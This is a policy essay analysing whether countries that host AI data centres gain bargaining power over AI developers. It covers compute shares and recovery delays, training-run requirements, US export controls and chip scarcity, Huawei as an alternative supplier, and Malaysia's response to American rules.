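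Leicht's rough threshold for an "AI oil power" is 5% of the world's AI computing power, because a major oil power in the 2010s controlled about that share of oil production. Saudi Arabia produces about 9% of the world's crude oil. Five per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be one million, about four times the first phase in Abu Dhabi. Writing in 2025, Leicht thought that the UAE could plausibly have two million during 2026 if everything went well. Epoch AI now expects the Stargate site to reach two million in early 2028, when that number will be a smaller share of the world total.

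Compute also differs from oil because it can't be stored. Oil consumers can draw on reserves when a supplier holds back, but an interruption in compute hurts users at once. Leicht suggests that a host might need less than 5% for this reason. The host loses too, because idle chip time can't be recovered, whereas an oil producer that cuts output can sell the oil later.

Idle chips also become a smaller part of the world's supply every month. Suppose that world compute triples each year, a rate that Epoch AI uses in one of its illustrations, and that a host adds nothing. Its share after *t* years is then:

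share after *t* years = starting share ÷ 3^*t*

A host that began with 5% would have 1.7% after one year and less than 0.6% after two. An oil field does not shrink like this relative to the market. To maintain its share, the host would have to keep importing chips at the same pace as everyone else, which is difficult during a dispute with its supplier.

When OPEC members cut production, the price rises and they earn more on the oil they still sell. A compute host mostly lacks this advantage as well. A shortage of compute would also raise prices, but the hyperscalers own most of the world's supply and would collect most of the gain. The host would profit only from chips that it owned and kept running.

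The analogy with oil is probably weakest on ownership. Oil exporters generally sell their own oil, whereas a host that shuts down a foreign company's data centre interferes with someone else's property and can expect legal claims and retaliation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they write that a data centre built by Microsoft in Kenya would still be largely foreign-operated, and that Kenya would not automatically control the models trained there.

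Leicht suggests that a host could restrict supply less openly, by reporting energy shortages, double bookings or necessary repairs. That might raise prices without starting a confrontation, but it would be a poor way to win concessions, because a developer that believes these explanations has no reason to change its policies.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that power lies instead with states that use "privileged positions in networks" to make others comply, which they call "weaponized interdependence". Finance is the best-known example. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, has its headquarters in Belgium, but GeopolX's *Weaponized Interdependence* describes it as operating under effective American influence. The United States can exclude a country from the financial system with devastating effect.

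Belgium is the host country in that example, but it does not have most of the power. If AI works the same way, a government should worry less about where the machines are and more about which parts of the network everyone else depends on. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate. A data centre would be such a part only if developers could not do without it.

### Countries without a use for their compute

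Leicht's main objection is that many governments are buying compute without knowing what they want it for. At home, they could use it to run specialised AI for sensitive or vital systems, run all the AI their economy uses, train specialised models, or train frontier models. These four goals call for different chips, levels of security and amounts of capacity. Most of the projects Leicht reviewed aimed for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents and fitted none of the four, a position Leicht calls "No Man's Land".

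The hardware may be less of a problem than this suggests. A site with 250,000 H100-equivalents would be large enough to train a model like GPT-6 Astra. But a country would also need researchers who could build such a model, and Leicht observes that almost every well-funded attempt to catch up with the leading developers has failed. Renting out the chips would not be easy either, because a site with high electricity prices and no long-term customers has to compete with the Gulf and the hyperscalers.

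A host can tax and regulate a data centre even if it has no use for the compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the tax could become important. If AI shifts income from workers to companies, countries with none of the relevant companies may lose part of their tax base, and hosting data centres is one way to keep some of that activity taxable.

This reply works best when a foreign company pays for the site. A government that buys the chips itself is largely taxing its own investment, and it bears the loss if customers do not come. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves advise governments not to spend scarce public money subsidising such a lucrative industry.

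Leicht does see one advantage that could outlast any particular generation of chips, the ability to get them running quickly and cheaply. Western countries may end up with more chips than they can power and would then need a host that can run the surplus. Leicht expects the UAE to be able to do this and thinks Saudi Arabia might, but rules out the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea because of their energy prices and regulation.

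## How easily can a developer replace a host country?

When a host closes a data centre, the world loses some compute, but companies add more every month. One way to measure the damage is therefore by the delay until compute returns to its previous level.

### The delay from a lost share

Suppose that world compute doubles every *D* months and that a host permanently removes a share *s* of it. The rest keeps doubling at the same rate, and it gets back to the original total after *t* months, when:

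(1 − s) × 2^(t/D) = 1

Solving for *t* gives the delay:

delay = D × log2(1 ÷ (1 − s))

In *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Emberson fitted a trend to quarterly chip sales and found that capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives a 90% range of six to eight months. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that growth in quarterly sales had slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months.

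The table shows the delay at both rates, and at a slower one for comparison.

| Share of compute lost | Doubling every 7 months | Every 9 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 days | 20 days | 27 days |
| 20% | 2.3 months | 2.9 months | 3.9 months |
| One third | 4.1 months | 5.3 months | 7.0 months |

A host with 5% of world compute, Leicht's threshold for an "AI oil power", could set the world back by only about three weeks. Losing the first phase in Abu Dhabi, which is 1.3% of the compute sold by the end of 2025, would set it back by four or five days. Even a 9% loss would take about five weeks of growth to replace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues may still be right that losing a single-digit percentage would do real harm, since prices would rise and some customers would lose service.

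The formula treats the loss as permanent. If a host closed a fifth of the world's compute for a month and then reopened it, the world would lose only about six days' worth of computing. The formula also assumes that the number of new chips falls in proportion to the loss, which makes sense if companies pay for new chips with earnings from existing ones. If chip production and data centre construction continue as before, compute recovers a little sooner, after *D* × log2(1 + *s*) months. For a 20% loss and a seven-month doubling time, recovery takes 1.8 months instead of 2.3.

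AI progress also depends on more than compute, so a delay in compute need not cause an equal delay in progress. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes most progress, perhaps 60 to 80%, to better algorithms, which a host cannot switch off. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so losing some compute would slow that work too.

The delay from losing compute is proportional to the time compute takes to double, so a host becomes more important as growth slows. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and sees no guarantee of rapid growth after that. If compute took two years to double, losing a fifth of it would cause a delay of nearly eight months. If compute stopped growing, the world would not recover the lost share.

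### One developer's dependence on a site

A site with a small share of the world's compute can hold a large share of one company's. The clearest example is Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the campus had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 3% of the compute then running worldwide, and presumes that Anthropic was its only or main user. Anthropic had between 1.1 and 1.3 million H100-equivalents, so about two-fifths of its compute was on this campus.

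Applying the formula to Anthropic requires the company's own growth rate. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that OpenAI's spending on compute was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. If compute grows as fast as spending, Anthropic's doubles every six months. Losing the campus would then have delayed the company by four to five months, compared with about nine days for the world as a whole.

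Anthropic has since spread its compute over more sites. If its total compute has quadrupled since the end of 2025, New Carlisle's current 818,000 H100-equivalents would be about 17% of it, and losing them would set Anthropic back about a month and a half. So a host country may have its best chance to pressure a fast-growing developer early, when the developer has only a few large sites.

OpenAI was never that dependent on Abu Dhabi. The first phase there amounted to a seventh of the company's compute at the end of 2025. If that compute has also quadrupled, the share is now less than 4%, and OpenAI could replace it with about ten days of growth. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12, the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would be about 8% of the total, or roughly three weeks of growth.

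These delays would apply if the developer waited for its other sites to grow, but it could also rent replacement chips. Colossus 1, which Anthropic rented from SpaceXAI, has more computing capacity than the first phase in Abu Dhabi. The deal also included part of Colossus 2. Its annual cost could be more than double what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, and Epoch AI suspects the price included a large premium.

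A rough calculation suggests how much a host could cost a developer this way. One-year rentals of an H100 cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024. At $2, renting 253,000 of them for a year costs about $4.4 billion. A developer that left a host would presumably stop paying for the old site, so its extra cost would be the difference in price, or $1.3 billion a year if the replacement cost 30% more. By comparison, Josh You puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone at almost $10 billion.

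However, few companies have chips to rent. GPU-hour prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Colossus 1 became available because a competitor decided to give it up. A developer that lost a large site without warning might not find another of the same size at any price, and would then have to outbid many smaller customers for capacity.

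### How much compute a frontier model needs

A host might have leverage despite a small share of world compute if it had one of the few sites that could train a frontier model. Suppose that a training run takes 10^26 operations and the developer uses the 253,000 H100-equivalents of the first phase in Abu Dhabi. Each does about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is half the H100's 8-bit speed, and the developer gets 40% of that on average. The run then takes:

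10^26 ÷ (253,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 990,000 seconds, or about 11 days

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some models took considerably less and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's needs (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

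Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions. In a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), one commenter guessed that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations. Training GPT-6 Astra, at 9.4 × 10^26 operations, would take the Abu Dhabi site about 107 days on these assumptions, compared with the 66 days calculated earlier for 8-bit arithmetic. So a single 200-megawatt site could train nearly any model released so far, although the largest would occupy it for months.

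Many other sites could do the same. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that fourteen sites besides Abu Dhabi, thirteen in the United States and one in Malaysia, would have at least 250,000 H100-equivalents by early December. Some are probably late. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to have 990,000 by mid-November. That would place it among the five largest sites in Epoch AI's newer data, but it is not one of them.

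A developer willing to wait can choose from even more sites. At 100,000 H100-equivalents the run takes 29 days, and about 25 sites in the June data already had that many, all but two of them in the United States. The site at Sines in Portugal, with 32,000, would need about three months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a 100-megawatt data centre as "large, but no longer frontier-training scale". With recent Nvidia chips, such a site would have roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents and could finish the run in less than a month. Given Kaplan's disclosure, that description seems too strict, at least for most Claude models.

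A low requirement makes it easier for a country to host an important training run but harder to prevent one, because the developer could move the run to a couple of dozen other places.

The requirement may rise again. Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If that rate continues for two more years, the successor to a run that takes 11 days today would take about seven months on the same chips. Better algorithms lower the requirement, and McCandlish expects AI systems that do algorithmic research to speed up progress even if training runs do not grow much.

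### What else uses compute, and what can move

Even if a final training run occupies one site for a few weeks, Anthropic needs millions of chips because most of them do other work, such as the experiments and inference described earlier. Epoch AI believes that research and training together accounted for most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025.

Reinforcement learning, which follows a model's initial training on text, is another important use. The model attempts many tasks, a grader or an automatic test scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this is how models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. The gains can be large. According to Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text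 after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The 10^26 figure reportedly includes reinforcement learning on the released models, but a developer also runs many trials that never become part of one.

All this work differs in how easily a developer can move it:

| Work | Moving it to another site |
|---|---|
| Inference | Easy, if the new site has suitable chips and the developer may copy the model there |
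| Small experiments | Easy, since each needs few chips |
| Reinforcement learning | Fairly easy for the attempts, which different sites can generate separately |
| A large training run | Possible from a saved copy, but it needs many connected chips at one site |

During a long training run, developers regularly save the state of the model, so they lose only hours or days of work in a breakdown. Developers who keep a copy outside the host country still have the model if the government seizes the site. The type of chip can be a greater obstacle to moving. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips, while Anthropic divides its work between chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Anthropic therefore has more places to move its work, although software written for one type of chip must be adapted to run well on another.

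Because so much of the work can move, a host that closes a site reduces the developer's total compute, but the developer chooses which work to give up. If it loses a site in the middle of a training run, it can finish the run elsewhere, making room by cancelling its least valuable experiments or slowing service for free users. However, OpenAI and Anthropic may not be able to move research onto the chips that cloud companies use to sell their models, because the developers may not control those chips.

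Splitting one training run between distant sites is harder than moving it. In ordinary training, the chips all work on the same version of the model and combine their results after every step, so slow connections leave them idle. Google nevertheless trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres, using its own chips and network.

Researchers have also found ways to make the chips communicate less. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains separately for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. With eight groups, it performed as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication, but the models were tiny by today's standards. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. That took roughly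 6 × 10^22 operations, more than a thousand times fewer than 10^26. These experiments are weak evidence that a developer could train a frontier model across several countries. A developer that has lost a host probably won't need to if one of its other sites can fit the run.

### Time to power

Chips can go anywhere that has electricity and a suitable building, so a host's bargaining power depends on how scarce such places are. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the most detailed estimate. Their model calculates the value of the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. It covers construction, equipment, electricity, staff, taxes and revenue over twelve years, plus the business's value at the end. To estimate revenue, they assume that customers pay $10 an hour for each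 Nvidia GB200 unit and use 70% of the capacity.

A year's delay costs the American version of this data centre $543 million, compared with $441 million for doubled electricity prices and $172 million for a moderate tariff on servers. Doubled electricity prices cost less than a delay because electricity takes less than 5% of revenue in the main American scenario, while a delay holds up all of the revenue. If the developer uses the site itself, a delay also puts it behind its competitors in research.

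Countries differ most in "time to power", which runs from a project's approval to its first working chips.

| Country | Estimated time to power |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months |
| United States | 24 months |
| United Kingdom | 34 months |
| South Korea | 40 months |
| Germany | 42 months |

These estimates leave out early planning, permits and the time a site of this size takes to reach full capacity, which is about a year. They also assume a favourable location within each country, such as Texas in the United States. Individual projects vary widely. The first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene took 13 months, while an American company in Mumbai needed six years from buying the land to opening a 100-megawatt site.

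On this evidence, Germany has little to bargain with, because a company unhappy with its terms could build the same data centre in the United States a year and a half sooner. The UAE is in a slightly better position. Before any effect of the war with Iran, the data centre was worth 3.5% more there than in the United States, or about $350 million. In principle, the UAE could demand up to that amount, in money or in conditions, before the company would do better to build in the United States. A six-month delay costs about the same, so a company that expected Emirati officials to delay it that long would have no financial reason to choose Abu Dhabi.

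The limit applies only while the developer has a choice. A developer that wants sites in both countries, because neither can provide power fast enough, would accept worse terms. The American lead in speed is also fragile, since an extra year's delay would move the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. In 2023, the average wait to connect a new power source to the grid in the United States was five years, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers, which grids need to change the voltage, take more than two years to reach North American buyers, and sometimes five. Many companies now install their own gas turbines while they wait.

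A host whose advantage is speed could lose it when another government reforms its permits or its grid. If India shortened its timeline by a year, for example, it would rise from fifth place to second. The ranking is less certain than its exact figures make it look because much of the relevant data is confidential, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put more weight on the trends than on any specific number.

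### Cost and trust

In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), the World Bank economist Michael Lokshin asked whether countries with cheap energy could earn money by exporting compute. He built a trade model of 85 countries, each of which can produce compute and sell it abroad. Distance adds to the cost because signals take time to travel. The model also includes a "sovereignty premium", an extra cost for buyers who distrust the country where the machines are.

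The cost of producing compute differs by only 12 to 20% between countries. Hardware makes up about 90% of that cost and is priced much the same everywhere, so even very cheap electricity saves little. Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers, but once the model includes distrust, they lose nearly all their potential exports to the rich countries of the OECD.

The countries with the lowest costs do not always attract the most investment. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has only 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in the industry. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment of any developing countries, and all three are in the middle of the cost ranking. Financing costs are part of the reason. If a local company has to pay lenders and investors 10 percentage points more than a hyperscaler does, each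 GPU-hour costs about $0.29 more. That is roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest countries. A rich host such as the UAE can avoid much of this extra cost by investing its own money.

Lokshin concludes that the main obstacle is institutional credibility, which includes stable regulation, enforceable data rules, reliable power contracts and good political relations with the buyers' countries. The size of this effect is less certain than the cost figures, because distrust is harder to measure directly than electricity prices. Lokshin emphasises trust, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues emphasise speed, but they agree that cheap power alone gives a country little advantage.

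Companies build data centres where they expect the government to leave the machines running, so a host that threatens to switch them off to gain leverage gives future customers a reason to go elsewhere. Because production costs are similar across countries, those customers would save little by risking a shutdown there.

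## What power do the United States and its chip companies keep over foreign data centres?

A host country can shut down the machines on its territory, but it usually cannot replace them. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and the US government decides which foreign buyers need a licence to get them. American companies also operate many foreign sites and develop most of the leading models. The table gives a rough judgement of how each control works against a data centre abroad.

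| Control | Who holds it | Effect on chips already installed | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | US government | None | Stops shipments at once, but the site feels it over months or years |
| Conditions on use | US government | Limits who may use them | Months, through the threat to later shipments |
| Ownership or operation | American companies, under American law | Can stop them | Hours or days |
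| Model weights and updates | The developer | They run, but without the newest models | Immediate where the developer runs the servers, otherwise months |
| Spare parts and software support | Nvidia and server makers | Fewer of them work as time passes | Months or years |

### New chips and installed chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports, has authority over chips that never enter the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but American law covers foreign products that depend on American technology. The bureau's latest rule keeps this worldwide reach for advanced AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

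Refusing an export licence does not affect the chips a host already has. If Washington stopped shipments to Stargate UAE after the first phase, the site would keep its 253,000 H100-equivalents but go without about seven-eighths of the capacity projected for early 2028. So the threat is strong against a government that plans to expand, but much weaker against one that would be content to run its existing chips for a few years.

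The United States also restricts what foreign data centres may do with their chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply large amounts of American computing power to companies from China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, wherever the data centre is. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

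The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster give it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the threshold in H100-equivalents is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That is 0.3% of the first phase in Abu Dhabi. The bureau counts linked data centres together, so a company cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across them.

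Regulating remote access to computing power is a large change for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that since 2009 the bureau had not treated the remote supply of computing power as an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

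Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Washington therefore claims authority over chips already in use, but enforces it largely by threatening to withhold future ones. Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's statements about the legal status of existing arrangements contestable.

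The Bureau of Industry and Security has so far avoided forcing data centres to close. In May 2026 guidance, it reminded exporters that chips for Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence even outside China, but it did not require data centre operators acting in good faith to stop using or servicing their chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026) adds that this holds "until further notice", which implies that the bureau thinks it could restrict servicing too.

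A ban on servicing would work slowly, because chips and network parts would fail one at a time and an operator could keep some servers running with parts from others. Installed software would continue to run, although new models might need newer versions. A host that cuts the power stops the whole site the same day, so withholding spare parts would be a poor response to a sudden shutdown.

### American operators and American models

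An American operator can act much faster. OpenAI and Oracle are due to run the machines at Stargate UAE, and they could stop work there within hours if the US government ordered them to leave. G42 would still have the building and probably the chips, and might restart the site with its own engineers or another customer. If an American company owned the chips as well, the host country would have to seize them before restarting the site.

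The November rule gives American companies an advantage in some host countries. Shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment. Google can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia with these chips without the licence that a Malaysian company would need. If the rule lasts, American companies will probably own a larger share of the chips in these countries, and Washington will be able to influence more data centres through their owners.

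Developers now hold most of the control over their models. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have required export licences for the weights of some advanced models, but the November rule removed that requirement. A developer that runs its own servers abroad can delete a model from them or stop sending new versions. A local company that already has a copy can keep using it, though the copy will become outdated. A host that loses access to American models can also run open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Withholding a model therefore makes the host's chips less valuable but not useless.

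### Chip location checks

The US government needs to know where exported chips are to enforce any of its export conditions. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for checking their location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as site inspections, company statements, or signals from the chip that reveal its location.

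The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March, and the bill is one of three on chip security that senators have considered adding to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December.

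The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

Even if Congress passes the bill this month, the checks may be a year away. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the House committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to one year to impose the requirement. Rehman also objects that the bill allows periodic inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for, rather than requiring random ones. The requirement would apply at export or transfer, so it would miss most chips already in place. The bill's stated purpose is to detect diversion, and the requirement would help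 Washington find a chip but not turn it off.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its successors

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to limit AI compute worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, put countries into three tiers. According to Harithas (2025) in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, eighteen allies would have had almost unrestricted access to chips, and countries under an American arms embargo would have had none. Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Malaysia, were in the middle tier.

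American companies that met many security requirements could get a general authorisation to build abroad. They had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and at least 75% in the top tier as a whole, with no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. Each middle-tier country also had an allocation of 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027. A company from one of these countries could apply for a higher limit of its own, which would have reached about 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 a year later.

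The 7% limit would have restricted the leverage of any single host. By the formula used earlier, a company whose compute doubles every six months would replace a 7% loss in about 19 days. The limits would also have stopped Stargate UAE from growing to its planned size under an Emirati owner. Its first phase fits within 270,000 H100-equivalents, but the 2 million projected for 2028 is more than six times the limit for the end of 2027.

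The rule was less suited to keeping middle-tier countries from training frontier models. According to Harithas, it aimed to hold them at least a generation behind the frontier, which it set at 10^26 operations. But a country's entire allocation of 49,901 H100-equivalents, running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, could have completed a run of that size in about 58 days. Jared Kaplan says most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 needed fewer than 10^26 operations.

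The limits never took effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from the industry and from American partners and allies. This is the best evidence that hosts can influence American terms, but it is hard to say how much the hosts contributed, because powerful American businesses also opposed the limits. Chip companies wanted to sell more chips, and cloud companies wanted to build abroad.

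For the next eighteen months, no general framework replaced the rule. Washington negotiated individually with some governments, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Morrison Foerster says it was still unclear which parts of the old rule applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the administration's policy on advanced chip sales to China in January 2026. It caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. The sales also must not divert factory capacity from chips for American users.

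The November rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. It also restored licence requirements for groups of countries that include China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and added the five countries named above. Neither the bureau's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its changes includes a cap on how much compute a country may host or how much an American company may build abroad. The 758 H100-equivalents are the threshold at which a site needs a licence to serve certain customers, and a site with no such customers can be any size.

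The Gulf states have no published cap, but they need licences, so they can import only as many chips as Washington approves, and officials can change their minds between shipments. Most European countries need no licence based on their location, but the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The bureau also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

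Over these two years, hosts and companies helped to defeat one set of American terms, but the US government also wrote the next set. The bureau put its November rule into effect first and invited comments afterwards. Singapore's prime minister called American claims about excess capacity in Singapore "misguided and wrong", according to a headline in The Straits Times, but the country was still on the list in early December.

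### Scarce chips

American control over chips matters most when chips are scarce. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that chip production has become the main limit on how fast companies can add compute. In 2024 and 2025, the most common limit was electricity for data centres.

The shortage begins with manufacturing. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, was running its 3-nanometre lines at or above full capacity. Its chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce. A new factory takes two to four years to build, and TSMC's planned capacity for its next generation of chips is booked through 2028. Memory chips are also scarce because the three main producers cut investment in 2023 and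 2024, when they were losing money.

This weakens the position of countries whose main offer is land and electricity. If developers have more powered buildings than they have chips to fill, another building adds nothing to their compute. The UAE's fast construction, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues value highly, is worth less to a company that cannot fill the site. A company with a confirmed place in the queue for chips can choose between hosts.

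Scarcity also makes an American threat to withhold chips more credible, because a supplier with a long waiting list loses little when its government blocks one customer. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty held up sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Nvidia moved its production capacity at TSMC to newer chips that OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered. If chips were plentiful, Nvidia would lose a sale with each refusal and have more reason to lobby against it.

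CNAS concludes that the chip shortage gives the United States more leverage. That seems right, but Washington shares this power with several companies. Washington can block a sale to Abu Dhabi. Nvidia decides which of its permitted customers come first, and TSMC decides how much Nvidia can make. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Even with a licence, a new host can't buy chips already promised to hyperscalers under long contracts.

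A chip shortage strengthens a host country that already has its chips, because a tenant would struggle to replace a closed site. The shortage weakens a host that is still waiting for chips, and may weaken any host that later wants more.

The shortage may not last. TSMC's chief executive expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027, but the head of the memory producer SK Hynix thought the shortage of memory could continue until 2030. CNAS wants the United States to export chips "aggressively" to allies and democratic partners because American companies need data centre capacity there. Power was still Microsoft's main concern in late 2025. If electricity becomes the tightest limit again, countries that can supply it will be in a better bargaining position.

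### The Chinese alternative

Washington risks driving hosts to other suppliers if it refuses too many licences, as Harithas argued in opposing the AI Diffusion Rule. Governments that had accepted American controls on China might reconsider once the controls applied to them, and wealthy countries in the middle tier would resent depending on American goodwill. Harithas expected these countries to seek a place in the top tier first. The long-term danger was that they would gradually move out of American control, towards China or a separate set of technologies that was good enough for their needs.

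The option of buying Chinese chips gives a host bargaining power now only if China has chips to sell. Harithas thought in February 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could not replace Nvidia in the short term because it was one or two generations behind in both chip performance and manufacturing. Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 supports that view.

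A generous calculation shows how little that is. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total grows 3.3-fold in 2026, they will sell another 46 million. Even if Nvidia made every one of them, Huawei's output would be less than:

46 million × 0.04 ≈ 1.8 million H100-equivalents

The planned gigawatt of data centre capacity in Abu Dhabi needs about 2 million chips. A full year of Huawei's production could not fill that one site, and Chinese companies, which are very short of chips, want the same supply.

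A smaller host has a more realistic alternative. Fifty thousand H100-equivalents would be about 3% of that upper estimate, and the Chinese government might consider a new partner worth that many chips. Such a country could run public services and published Chinese models on Huawei chips. American officials who want to limit Chinese influence might offer it better terms to prevent this.

But a country that switched to Huawei chips would lose most of its leverage over American developers. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, and a data centre full of Huawei chips would have no American tenant for the host to pressure. The option of using Chinese chips can therefore help a host negotiate for access to chips, but it does little to help a host influence how OpenAI or Anthropic develop AI. It would become more useful if Huawei's production grew much faster than Nvidia's for several years.

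### Malaysia

Malaysia's government has repeatedly changed its rules to satisfy Washington, even though the country has had more to bargain with than most hosts. It had the largest operating site outside the United States in Epoch AI's June data, and AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports nearly $100 billion of data centre investment there since 2021.

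Reports in July 2025 said the United States was considering limits on AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia introduced its own control about a week later, according to Chee's *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control* (2025). The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reported that exporting powerful American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, would immediately require a permit. The government used a general power over goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*.

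Malaysia also negotiated a trade agreement with the United States that covers export controls. The text published by The American Presidency Project refers to "increased alignment on national and regional economic security matters". The question of sovereignty came up so often that Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, addresses it in the opening section of its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025).

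Despite this, the United States put Malaysia on its list in November 2026. That month it also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six related firms on suspicion of diverting Nvidia hardware to China. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should comply with the new rule. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the Malaysian government ordered the operators of 117 approved projects not to do business with the blacklisted firms.

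On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that he would accept American conditions on American companies but would not let those conditions stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia. However, The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him speaking about chips produced in Malaysia. He did not claim that Chinese companies had a right to use imported Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres, which the November rule restricts. He said of the conditions on American companies that "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

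His remark suggests that data centres were only part of the pressure. Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States is worth 233 billion ringgit, according to The News International, so Malaysia has more reason to avoid a dispute than a host with less American trade. The case is still discouraging for other hosts, because Malaysia had a lot of capacity running and apparently did not threaten to use it as leverage.

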